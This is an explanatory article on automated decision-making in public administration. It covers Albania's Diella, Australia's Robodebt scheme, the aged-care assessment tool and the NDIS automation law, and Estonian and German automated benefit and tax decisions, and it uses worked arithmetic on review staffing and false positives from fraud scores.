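# AI Decision-Making in Government and Society

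## What it means for a machine to decide

Automated decision-making is the use of software to settle questions that an official, judge, doctor or trader would otherwise settle, such as whether a family gets housing benefit, which tax return an inspector opens, whether an insurer pays for an operation, or when a fund sells its shares. Tax and welfare offices have worked towards it for decades, at first with programs that did little more than the calculations set out in law. Later systems estimate risks from past cases, and the newest ones read documents and carry out several steps of a task in a row. People commonly call all of this "AI deciding", a phrase that leaves out how the software reached its answer and whether anyone looked at the case before the answer took effect.

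An automated decision is one that takes effect without a person judging the individual case. Decision support is software that recommends, ranks or drafts while a person formally decides.

### From a claim to a legal effect

Suppose a woman who has lost her job applies online for unemployment benefit. The agency's software combines the data in her form with her past earnings from the tax office and her address from the population register. A program then applies the conditions in the benefits law, such as a minimum number of months in work and a ceiling on other income. It produces an output, for example "entitled, 1,140 euros a month". At this point the output is a row in a database and has no effect on her. It becomes a decision when the agency adopts it, and it has legal effect once the agency notifies her. The money then falls due or, if the agency has refused her claim, her time to appeal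 starts.

The program makes an automated decision if it sends the notice overnight. If the same program, with the same output, instead places the claim in a caseworker's queue and the caseworker presses "approve", that is decision support, even if the caseworker pressed the button four hundred times that day. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) treats prediction, recommendation, decision and execution separately and calls for an auditable record of all four. Such a record would at least let an outsider see how long the claim stayed open on the caseworker's screen.

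Software can also hurt the claimant before anyone has decided her claim. If another program marks the claim as likely fraud, the agency may hold the payment until an investigator is free. She then cannot pay the rent, even though nobody has refused her claim. If nothing was wrong with the claim, the flag was a false positive.

### How the software gets there

A rule-based system applies conditions that people wrote in advance. Several US states run their benefit programmes this way, on platforms such as Florida's ACCESS and California's CalWIN. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that these platforms typically failed because rules were coded wrongly or the code distorted policy. A correctly coded rule can also cause harm. The paper gives the example of a rule that refuses benefits to anyone with more than six months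 of continuous unemployment, which may exclude women who were on maternity leave.

A risk score is a numerical estimate, based on past cases, of how likely a person or claim is to have some feature. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It uses logistic regression, a formula that weights each recorded fact about a family and turns the total into a probability. Auditors can read these weights, but they can't usefully read those of a large neural network, so they have to run test cases through it and study the results.

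A language model is trained on large amounts of text and builds its answer piece by piece, predicting what should come next. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that if a user asks the model for its reasons, the reasons it gives may not match what produced the answer. New York City used such a model for MyCity, a chatbot for business owners, which wrongly told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips.

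An AI agent takes a series of actions towards a goal, choosing each step based on the previous one. Most agents are language models with access to other software. Estonia is rebuilding its government chatbot, Bürokratt, in this way so that it can query state databases by itself when a citizen's question requires it.

How a reviewer can check a machine's decision depends on the type of system. A caseworker can find a mistake in a pension calculation by comparing it with the statute. A score of 17 for one family is harder to check because it expresses a probability, and reviewers need many cases to tell whether such scores are misleading. They have to compare an AI-written draft with its source documents, and they may need to watch an agent while it works, because by the time it finishes it has already acted. Researchers often overlook these differences. In a sample of highly cited papers on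 AI in government, Rystrøm and colleagues found that 31% motivated their work with a different kind of system from the one they studied, and 41% drew conclusions broader than that system could support.

### Where a person can stand

Human review means that a person checks a machine's output, before or after it takes effect. In the strictest arrangement, a person reviews every case and can override the output, which means replacing it with another decision. Our claimant's file then waits until a caseworker approves it.

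Many offices let software process ordinary cases and have staff handle the exceptions. This saves much labour, but the software usually picks the exceptions, so staff do not review an error that it fails to flag as doubtful.

Staff can also check a sample of decisions afterwards. Sampling is good for finding patterns, such as a rule that gives wrong results for seasonal workers, but it does little for a seasonal worker whose file wasn't in the sample. Or an institution can provide no reviewer at all, in which case the claimant has to notice the mistake, understand it and appeal before the deadline.

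All of these positions except the last assume that a reviewer who opens a file would catch an error in it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, makes that doubtful, and experiments have measured its effect. A person may also be held responsible for an outcome they had little real control over, a risk that Rystrøm and colleagues call the "moral crumple zone."

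### Albania's AI minister

An institution's announcements may not reveal which position its staff will hold. Albania's Diella started in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped citizens use the state's online services portal, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a member of his cabinet. Reuters' *Albania appoints AI bot as minister to tackle corruption* reports that he said it would manage and award all public tenders, and that the government gave no details of any human oversight. Taken literally, the announcement describes automated decision-making over every contract the state puts out to private companies.

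The legal text was more limited. Nicolas Kayser-Bril's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* cited a decree of 19 September 2025 under which Rama himself took responsibility for setting up and running the system. Rama soon narrowed the promise too. In February 2026, El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* reported that he denied the government was delegating final decisions to Diella, but still promised tenders entirely free of corruption.

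A year after Diella's appointment, there was little to oversee. Reida Kashta, the director of the Public Procurement Agency, told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was still in development and that officials had barely finished drafting its technical specifications. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) reported her remarks and added that the government had never named a person legally responsible for Diella's decisions. The opposition has taken the question of who is legally responsible to the Constitutional Court.

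In November 2026 Rama presented a new model of centralised procurement. According to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, the government's own account of the event, technology will support every step but people will still make the decisions. Under the plan, Diella will have a file on each business, drawn from more than 40 public registers, and will supervise technical specifications, price ceilings and the evaluation of bids. Rama also announced a companion system, Gjoni. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that he conceded that, contrary to the original idea, the process would not stay closed off on Diella's screen and anyone with concerns could check it by hand.

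None of this is running yet. In 2026, the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, said she wanted AI in procurement by autumn 2027, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*. Under the current plan, the "minister" that was to decide every tender will only provide decision support.

Meanwhile, Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors have accused the people who ran AKSHI, the National Agency for Information Society, which developed and operates Diella. They allege that its former director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, breached the equality of bidders in tenders and belonged to a structured criminal group. Prosecutors say the group steered contracts to favoured companies and that two businessmen at its centre intimidated rival bidders into dropping their complaints, according to Albeu's *Ish-drejtoresha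 e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj, paraqitet në SPAK për dosjen e tenderave*. Investigators have seized assets worth about 40 million euros from several suspects. Karçanaj was under house arrest until the High Court eased the terms. By 3 November 2026, she had to report to the judicial police twice a month and could not leave the country, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*. These remain accusations, and ABC Color found no sign that anyone had used Diella for wrongdoing.

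Prosecutors say that officials unlawfully set tender criteria to favour certain companies before anybody compared the bids. A program that scored the bids accurately against those criteria would have picked the favoured company. It also would not have detected that someone had frightened off a bidder. Andi Hoxhaj, a legal scholar at King's College London, told El País that it was too early to judge Diella, whose purpose was to detect irregularities among bidders and check whether they qualify. That is fair, and such a tool might well help, but it would check the companies, and the accused in this case include the officials who ran the tenders.

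### Why institutions automate, and what checking costs

Rama argued for Diella on the grounds that software has no cousins to favour. Most institutions turn to software because they receive more claims than their staff can read. The backlog does harm, since a person who waits eight months for a benefit goes without money they need, even if the decision is correct. Software costs little per extra case. It also treats like cases alike, where two caseworkers might read the same rule differently. But this consistency means that a programmer's misreading of a rule harms everyone in that situation at once, whereas a caseworker's misreading harms only the people whose cases they handle.

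Human review puts some of the saved labour back, and simple arithmetic gives the amount:

staff needed = decisions per day × minutes per review ÷ minutes worked per day

An agency that makes 10,000 decisions a day, with reviewers who each work seven hours a day, needs about 238 reviewers if each review takes ten minutes and about 24 if each takes one minute. In either case, the agency can truthfully state that a person reviews every decision. These figures are minimums because they leave out sick leave, training and days when twice as many claims arrive.

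The same calculation can start from the number of reviewers and give the time available for each decision. Real offices probably work this way, because the budget fixes the headcount first. Review capacity is the number of decisions the available staff can check properly in a given time. If an agency has 24 reviewers and 10,000 decisions a day, each file gets one minute. If the volume doubles and the headcount does not, each file gets thirty seconds, without the agency having to announce a change of policy. Volumes may well rise. Rystrøm and colleagues expect that AI agents acting for citizens could substantially increase demand for public services, because applying will take so little effort.

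Lighter forms of review need far fewer staff. If the software refers 5% of cases to staff, the 500 ten-minute reviews a day need about 12 people. A random sample of 100 cases a day needs between two and three, but it is less likely to catch rarer errors. If 2% of decisions are wrong, the sample has about an 87% chance of containing at least one of them. If one decision in a thousand is wrong, which still affects ten people a day, the chance drops to about 10%.

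### When systems feed one another

Decisions are increasingly linked, with one system's output serving as another's input and no person in between. The staffing sum leaves this out because it treats each decision as separate. If a clerk's typing error in the population register lists the invented claimant as having moved abroad, the benefits program reads the register that night and stops her payment. The housing program reads the benefits file and withdraws her rent supplement. A third program calculates what she now "owes" and schedules deductions. Every program has handled its input correctly. By the time she phones, several offices hold matching records that seem to confirm one another.

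Darapaneni and colleagues call a failure that spreads through such couplings a cross-layer cascade. An error can spread to more places as links are added, and there is less time to stop it when those links are fast.

Anders Sandberg's *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018) gives the most general account of the timing problem, and it predates today's language models. It describes a growing "cybernetic gap" between the speed of computation and the speed of control. A related "ethical gap" lies between the speed of computation and that of the human world, where people have to work out what the system should aim for. The reasoning comes from control theory. Someone who steers a boat using late information corrects for a course the boat no longer holds, oversteers, and swings it from side to side. A delay has the same effect as looking less often. An arrangement can therefore become unstable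 simply because the thing it controls has sped up, even if the same overseers work as well as they ever did.

Sandberg acknowledges that speed can also help control. An airbag's control unit decides whether to inflate the bag within 15 to 30 milliseconds of a crash, and nobody would want it to wait for a person's approval. Problems arise when the controller can't keep up. An overseer may be unable to follow the system or work out a response in time. Or each part may work properly while the many fast interactions between them produce behaviour that nobody intended, as in the 2010 "flash crash" on the US stock market.

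Sandberg also explained why people tend to drop out of such networks. The slowest participant sets the pace of an exchange, so fast systems have reason to deal mostly with other fast systems. Drone pilots already experience this. As the equipment speeds up, the pilot comes to limit performance but still takes the blame for poor results and morally questionable actions.

His paper is conceptual and measures nothing in a government office, where delays last days rather than milliseconds, but the same structure applies there. If an agency issues 10,000 decisions a day, gets 2% of them wrong after a faulty software update, and checks a sample every fifth working day, about 1,000 wrong decisions can go out before anyone looks. Other agencies' programs may have acted on many of them by then.

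One answer is an automatic brake, such as the circuit breakers that halt trading on stock exchanges when prices or volumes cross a set limit. Sandberg doubted that these are enough, because they stop the kinds of events their designers described in advance but may let others through and create a false sense of security. He also noted that governments can mandate speed limits, such as compulsory delays in trading. A benefits agency could similarly hold every stop-payment order for two days before other systems can read it. This would give a person time to review the order, though some overpayments would continue for two more days.

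## Australia's automated welfare decisions, from Robodebt to 2026

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government told hundreds of thousands of people that they owed it money, using a calculation that had no legal basis. The scheme became known as Robodebt. Australians have argued about automation in welfare ever since, and in 2026 the argument turned to a tool that sets home-care funding for older people and a law that lets computers make some decisions about disability support. In July 2026, the government said it would regulate automated decisions across federal agencies. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* linked the plan partly to the atmosphere Robodebt had left.

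### Income averaging

Unemployed Australians on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, and the law set their payment fortnight by fortnight. The tax office's records showed only what each employer had paid them over the year. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its Centrelink offices, compared the two records. When the tax figure was higher than a person's reported earnings, the department's software sent them a letter asking them to explain the gap online, normally within 21 days. If they didn't reply, or couldn't supply the details, the software divided the year's income by 26, treated the result as their earnings for each fortnight and recalculated the benefit. Anything they had been paid above the recalculated amount became a debt, often with a 10% recovery fee added.

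A hypothetical warehouse worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, A$26,000 in total, and nothing in the other 13. He claims benefits only while he is out of work and truthfully reports that he has no income. Under simplified rules, the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight. He can earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any of it, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents.

| In a fortnight without work | Actual income | Averaged income |
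|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit paid | A$500 | A$500 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |
| Apparent overpayment over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |

With the recovery fee he "owes" A$6,435, although he reported every dollar correctly.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight of the year. It goes wrong for casual workers, students with summer jobs and others who move in and out of work, and these people tend to be the ones who claim unemployment benefits for part of a year. It can also miss money owed to the state. If a man on benefits all year earns A$200 every second fortnight and hides it, his average is A$100, which is too little to reduce his benefits, so the program finds no overpayment.

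Robodebt was a rule-based system that did a division and a subtraction, with no risk score or language model. Anyone with a worker's payslips could have found the mistake in a few minutes, so the software's complexity does not explain why the system ran for four years.

### The checks the department took out

The department had matched tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. Its compliance officers chose the mismatches that looked most serious, asked the person about them and, if necessary, used their legal powers to get the employer's pay records. They sometimes averaged income too, but mostly as a last resort. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against federal agencies and first reported on the scheme in 2017, officers had handled about 20,000 cases a year, and the department expected the new system to start about 783,000 in the 2016–17 financial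 year. Assuming, as a guess, two hours per case, checking that many by hand would have taken some 950 officers working full time for a year.

The department shifted the work of checking income to the people who received its letters. They had to find payslips from as far back as 2010, in some cases from employers that had since closed, and type the figures into an online form. Someone who had changed address might never see the letter, and the program then averaged their income anyway. No officer chose the case, rang the employer or read the file before the debt notice went out, so only the person wrongly charged was in a position to notice the error, and they first had to work out how the agency had calculated the debt.

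The department received many complaints over the summer of 2016–17. It rewrote its letters, changed the online form and brought staff back into parts of the process, but it kept averaging income. From then on, staff handled some of the unlawful debts, but any reviewer who had to apply the same formula as the program would reach the same wrong answer.

Correcting mistakes was also slow. In a later report, which the law blog barnoldlaw (2021) reproduced, the Ombudsman described complaints about missing records, delays in reassessments and reviews, and problems with interest charges and bankruptcy.

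### Legal warnings and the end of the scheme

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, advised that debts based on smoothed annual income might not be consistent with the legislation. An early brief to the minister therefore noted that the plan would need a change in the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 stated that no change was needed.

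In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, began to set averaged debts aside. He reasoned that the agency had to prove a debt, and that an annual average is not evidence of what somebody earned in a particular fortnight. The department neither appealed nor changed its practice. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other people with the same kind of debt had no way to learn of them. In 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz gave the Department of Social Services a draft opinion that was just as unfavourable, and the department never had it finalised.

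Legal action in the Federal Court stopped the scheme. Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, brought test cases in 2019 for Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato. The agency cut Masterton's debt to zero, which left the court little to decide in her case. The government conceded Amato's case in November 2019, two months after the Solicitor-General advised that averaging alone could not support a debt. The court declared her debt invalid, and the department stopped relying on averaging alone that same month.

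The government promised refunds of about A$721 million in May 2020. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a first class-action settlement in 2021, he put the unlawful claims at A$1.76 billion or more, against about 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them had paid a total of A$751 million. Some of the people the scheme pursued went without food, and some killed themselves. The 2021 settlement added A$112 million in compensation, but it did not take account of evidence later uncovered by a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry. The claimants' lawyers went back to court. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reported that Justice Jonathan Beach approved a further A$475 million in June 2026 for about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS put the total cost to the government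 at more than A$2.4 billion, whereas ministers had expected the scheme to save well over A$1 billion.

### The Royal Commission on automation

Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led the Royal Commission and published her report in July 2023. Most of it concerns officials and ministers who ignored or hid legal advice. Holmes also found that taking people out of the process had been a key factor in the harm, and two of her 57 recommendations deal directly with automation.

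Holmes wanted the government to consider one consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear path to review for anyone affected. Under that framework, according to iTnews' *Gov to make automated decision-making transparent*, agencies would explain in plain language how a process works and release their business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. She also proposed a new or expanded public body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The government agreed to consider the framework, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*.

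Publishing the rule would probably have shortened Robodebt considerably, because any welfare lawyer who saw "annual income divided by 26" would have known what was wrong with it. Tribunal member Terry Carney recognised the problem from only a few individual files.

An audit body might also have caught a second failure that was already under way. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* examined a system that suspends or cancels the payments of jobseekers who miss appointments or other obligations. Parliament changed the law in 2022 to require officials to consider a person's circumstances before cancelling payments, but nobody made sure the system was updated, and the agencies kept using processes designed for the old law. The Ombudsman found 964 cancellations made this way up to July 2024. Austaxpolicy, a tax and welfare policy site, summarised the finding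 as being that these cancellations were unlawful.

### A tool for home-care funding

Older Australians who need help at home apply to Support at Home, a federal programme that pays for services such as nursing, cleaning and meals. An assessor interviews them and enters their answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital questionnaire that replaced an older form in July 2024. Since November 2025, the tool's algorithm has set each person's funding class. A second algorithm sets their priority in the queue. *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, a page from the national auditor (ANAO), describes the funding algorithm as "rules-based". It also reports that about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, and that the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days.

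There are eight ongoing levels of funding, from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. Being placed one level too low can cost a person between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year, according to *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*, an analysis published in Hindustan Times. The analysis also criticises how the designers set the scores. Ideally, they would have assessed many people, recorded what care each needed and received, and checked how each person fared, but there is no public evidence that anyone did this. Instead, experts estimated how much support a given set of answers warranted. The questionnaire combines 11 established tests, each with its own margin of error, and the errors can add up.

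This makes the aged-care tool harder to check than Robodebt, even though both follow written rules. The warehouse worker's correct benefit can be calculated from his payslips. Placing a woman with early dementia and a bad hip in level 4 or level 5 requires a judgement about her needs, which the tool's designers made in advance for everyone with the same combination of answers.

Assessors couldn't change the tool's result. HelloCare (2026), an aged-care news site, reported that the department had earlier promised in its guidance that they would be able to. The tool had an override function earlier in its development, but the government dropped it in a late change to the Aged Care Rules. The change was unexplained and shocked the sector, according to The Weekly SOURCE (2026), a trade publication. Lynda Henderson, who had helped design the tool, said she felt "fury" at what it had become.

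The government maintains that people remain in charge. In the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Melbourne Drive* (2026), Sam Rae, the aged care minister, said that a qualified human always does the assessment, an "assessment delegate" signs off the classification, and only the application of the rules in between is automatic. Internal emails in the department's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) also say that delegates make the decision, but that they must follow the criteria, methods or procedures in the rules, which point to the algorithm. A delegate who has to sign whatever class the algorithm produces isn't judging the case, so although the system is formally decision support, its effect on the older person is that of an automated decision.

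### What the review requests show

People who disagree with their class can ask for an internal review. By 23 January 2026, the department had received 414 requests and resolved two of them, according to *Assessment failures escalate as review requests surge*, a release from the Nationals, an opposition party. A Senate inquiry later heard that there had been 834 requests, according to iTnews. The total reached 989 by June and later passed 1,000.

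The department completed more than 200,000 assessments in the 2024–25 financial year. If volumes have stayed similar, fewer than one person in a hundred has asked for a review. This may be because most people got a reasonable result, or equally because they didn't know what to object to, since applicants often never learn which answers led to their score and many of them are frail.

Completed reviews are more informative, though the early and later results differ widely. Early on, officials told senators that they had finalised 181 reviews and changed the decision in 24, or 13%, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* gives later figures, by which time reviewers had confirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132, while people had withdrawn 215 requests. Reviewers therefore changed 59% of the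 decisions they ruled on, or 30% if withdrawals are included. A withdrawal can mean that the person gave up or that a fresh assessment solved the problem. Neither percentage is an error rate for the tool as a whole, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have had a bad result.

One provider's experience suggests that outcomes did change in November 2025. Adrian Morgan, who manages the Queensland home-care company Flexi Care, wrote that 37% of its requests to raise a client's level now fail and end with a recommendation for a lower level. He said virtually none did before the change. These figures come from a single company, and they could mean either that the new system is too strict or that the old one was too generous.

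The government takes the second view. Garbutt-Young reports in *Minister backs aged-care automation likened to robodebt* that it introduced the tool to distribute money more fairly after the old system wrongly allocated more than A$4 billion. Rae argues that the rules have to be the same for everyone. This argument has some merit. Funding is limited, and more than 100,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help in mid-2026. If assessors could raise someone's class out of sympathy, the money would go to people with sympathetic assessors.

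### The Ombudsman's report and the override bill

The Ombudsman confirmed in April 2026 that his office was investigating complaints about the tool. The Australian Human Rights Commission supported the inquiry and called human oversight essential (*Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, 2026). In June the health minister, Mark Butler, announced a three-month review by his own department. Egan (2026), in *Human oversight not part of IAT review*, reported that the review would not consider whether a person should be able to overrule the algorithm, although the department had by then made it possible to correct errors in an assessment. Officials told senators they would spend A$18.1 million reviewing and refining the algorithm (The Medical Republic, *DoHDA to spend $18m on review of controversial assessment algorithm*).

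The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published his report on 26 October. He found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and doubted that it understood the legal framework it had created, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. The department had also failed to follow both of Holmes's recommendations on automation. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) adds that Anderson said that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box". The department had released information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, but Anderson wasn't sure outside experts could use it to reproduce a result.

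The department responded that it had run 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023 and had used the 200,000 assessments of 2024–25 to adjust the algorithm. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. His own investigation did not test whether the algorithm's clinical results were right or measure how often people received a wrong one, so after a year of complaints there is still no public estimate of the error rate.

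Anderson recommended that delegates be able to substitute their own decision when the result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. A similar bill already existed, the Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill 2026, which provides that the tool must support, not replace, assessors' professional judgement. The opposition health spokeswoman, Anne Ruston, sponsored it with the Greens and the independent senator David Pocock, and it passed the Senate on 2 July (The Greens, *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate*, 2026). Egan's *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (2026) reported the same day that Rae had promised the government would offer its own solution.

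The bill has since stalled in the House of Representatives, where the governing Labor party has a majority and moved to shut down debate (Aged Care Insite, 2026). In a November interim report, the Senate committee on Support at Home urged an immediate change in the law to let clinicians override the algorithms. The committee has extended its inquiry by a year, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

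The government's narrower alternative should allow people in exceptional circumstances to have their result looked at again from January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms is due in the first half of that year. Much will depend on how officials define "exceptional". The new route may well be enough when the algorithm misjudges a rare combination of illnesses, but if it sets a common condition one level too low, thousands of people will have the same problem and their circumstances will not be exceptional.

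The case for a general override is stronger here, provided that assessors must give written reasons. Soft-hearted assessors may use it too freely, but managers can see who overrides unusually often and check the files. The written reasons would also give the department an ongoing record, which it now lacks, of where trained people think the algorithm is wrong. Assessors have already interviewed the person, so using their judgement then takes far less time than a review months later.

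### Disability support and "evaluative determinations"

The National Disability Insurance Scheme funds support for Australians with lasting disabilities, and its costs have grown quickly. In May 2026 the government introduced a bill to slow that growth. The bill also lets the scheme use automated decision-making. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), it includes protections and requirements for how this is done.

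The bill alarmed lawyers because it allows computers to make "evaluative determinations". The official explanation, quoted by iTnews, defines these to include exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. A program can check whether a form arrived by the deadline, but the scheme's central test, whether a particular support is "reasonable and necessary" for a person, calls for an evaluation.

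The odd phrase about a state of mind probably comes from earlier law. Many Australian statutes require a decision-maker to be "satisfied" of something. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a majority of the Full Federal Court held that a computer-generated letter telling a man what he owed was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. If a law treats the computer's output as a state of mind, the output can count as a decision even when no official has thought about it, and people can no longer challenge it on that ground.

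Ed Santow, Australia's Human Rights Commissioner from 2016 to 2021 and now co-director of the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, objected that the bill would let the minister automate decisions that ordinarily rely on human judgement, in an area where people's most basic rights are at stake. He also objected that automated decisions would be harder to review than others. The Human Technology Institute (2026) argued in its submission to the Senate that the bill contained hidden limits on internal and external review. It asked for more safeguards and for a general law on government automation instead of a separate one for each agency. Santow and Sacher (2026) wanted Parliament to specify which kinds of decisions are and aren't safe to automate.

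The comparison with Robodebt is fair in one respect, but it understates how hard these decisions are to challenge. Robodebt's victims could in principle prove their case with payslips, whereas someone who thinks a program has undervalued their need for a support worker has no such document and needs a reviewer who is free to reconsider everything. Limits on review therefore do more damage when the automated decision involves judgement. The NDIS is also moving towards software that generates a person's budget from an assessment of their needs, which critics call "robo-planning", according to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*. This would closely resemble the aged-care tool.

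In July the government conceded some changes to the bill, including measures to make automated decisions more transparent (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill*, 2026). Parliament passed the bill on 19 August (NDIS Commission, *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act*, 2026), and it became law the next day (abilityNEWS, 2026). The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, welcomed some of the late protections. It still warned, in a statement that abilityNEWS summarised, that automating discretion and judgement could repeat the conditions that produced Robodebt. How much the agency will automate is not yet known, because the law permits automation but leaves the choice of decisions to later legal instruments.

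### The planned federal framework

Three years after Holmes recommended a common legal framework for automated decisions, Australia is still drafting one. In July 2026 the government assigned the work to the Attorney-General as one of five AI safety priorities. Pollock (2026), in *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*, reported that the framework's stated aim is fair, accurate and transparent decisions. Meanwhile, the disability law has passed without the framework in place.

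How the rules define an automated decision will affect which systems they cover. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, from a Senate inquiry into AI, uses a broad definition that includes software that recommends a decision, guides an official through the facts or makes an interim assessment. The aged-care tool falls under that definition. If the rules covered only decisions made without any human involvement, the delegate's signature might be enough to exclude the tool.

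Even finding out where agencies use automation is difficult. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, which oversees privacy and access to government information, examined the websites of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions. iTnews reported that only four disclosed that they did so, while nine more mentioned automation without confirming that they used it. None had published a policy on its use.

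A first general duty to disclose the use of automated decisions starts on 10 December 2026. Corrs' *Automated decision-making*, a law firm's guide, explains that organisations under the Privacy Act will have to describe this use in their privacy policies. A person could then learn that an agency uses a program for decisions like theirs. To challenge the result, they would still need to know which rule the program applied and which facts it used, and a privacy policy doesn't contain either.

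## Automatic payments and fraud scores in European benefit and tax offices

Some European benefit and tax offices have let software decide cases for years with little complaint, although Robodebt damaged the reputation of automated welfare in Australia. Similar offices also use software to choose whom to investigate, and this use has a much worse record.

### Estonia's family benefits and Germany's tax assessments

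When a child is born in Estonia, the birth goes into the population register. Software at the Social Insurance Board, which pays family benefits, picks up the new entry, looks up the family in other state registers and works out which benefits they can get. It then sends the parents an offer, as it has since 2019. Payments start after the parents log in, choose who should receive the money, check the account number and accept. No official looks at the case unless something in the registers doesn't fit.

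Estonia has only about 10,000 births a year, but the software still arrived years late and well over budget. The software also depends on what the registers contain, so an official has to determine who is owed what if the parents live apart, or if one of them works in another EU country and may have a claim there.

Since 2017, German law has allowed tax offices to issue an income tax assessment entirely by computer, provided nothing in the case needs an official's attention. Employers, pension funds and health insurers send their figures straight to the tax office, so the program can check much of a return against data that the taxpayer didn't supply. A risk filter holds back returns that look implausible. Taxpayers can also stop the automatic process by writing in a free-text field, because an official then has to read the return. The share of returns processed without an official varies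 between the federal states and has generally stayed well below half.

The Estonian and German systems both apply clear rules to good records and pass awkward cases to staff. Most people also like the result. Estonian parents get money they didn't have to ask for, and in a normal year some 12 million German employees get a tax refund, a little over €1,000 on average. But the lack of complaints is weaker evidence that the amounts are right than it looks, because someone who gets €1,000 back has little reason to check whether it should have been €1,100. German law deals with this by requiring tax offices to send a random sample of returns to officials for a full check.

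For Germany's new property tax, tax offices had to revalue some 36 million properties, and legislators wrote simplified formulas so that computers could do most of the work. Owners lodged millions of objections. In May 2024 the Federal Fiscal Court kept two of the valuation notices on hold because owners must be able to prove that their property is worth far less than the formula gives. The computers had applied the formula correctly, but the formula did not account for unusual houses.

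### Why most flags can be wrong

A risk score can make an inspector's work much more productive. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Tax and Customs Administration books good results using risk models* (2019) examined a fairly simple model that selects VAT refund claims for checking. The model raised the share of checked returns in which inspectors found errors from 17% to 34%, although about two in three still had no detected error.

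Results are usually worse where errors are rare. Suppose 2% of an office's 100,000 claims are wrong, and its model flags 70% of the wrong claims and 10% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 1,400 | 600 | 2,000 |
| Correct claims | 9,800 | 88,200 | 98,000 |
| All claims | 11,200 | 88,800 | 100,000 |

Only 1,400 of the 11,200 flags are right, or 12.5%. The other 9,800 are false positives. In general:

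share of flags that are right = (p × s) ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of claims that are wrong, s is the share of wrong claims that the model flags, and f is the share of correct claims that it flags.

The model is still useful, because an inspector who picked claims at random would find an error in only 2% of them. It produces many false flags because so many claims are correct. If 20% of claims were wrong, 64% of the claims the same model flagged would contain an error. With only 2% wrong, the office would have to cut the share of correct claims flagged from 10% to 1% to get a similar result, 59%.

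False positives also take up officials' time. If checking each of the 9,800 wrongly flagged families takes three hours, the office spends 29,400 hours on people who did nothing wrong, roughly the yearly work of 19 officials. The effect on the families depends on what the office does during the check. They may never notice if it only compares two records, but if it stops their payments, they go without that money while it checks.

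### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch childcare benefit covers part of what parents pay a nursery or childminder, up to 96% for families on low incomes. The tax authority pays it in advance and settles the final amount later. A poor family with several children in childcare could easily receive more than €10,000 a year, and might have to pay it all back if the authority later decided they had not been entitled to it.

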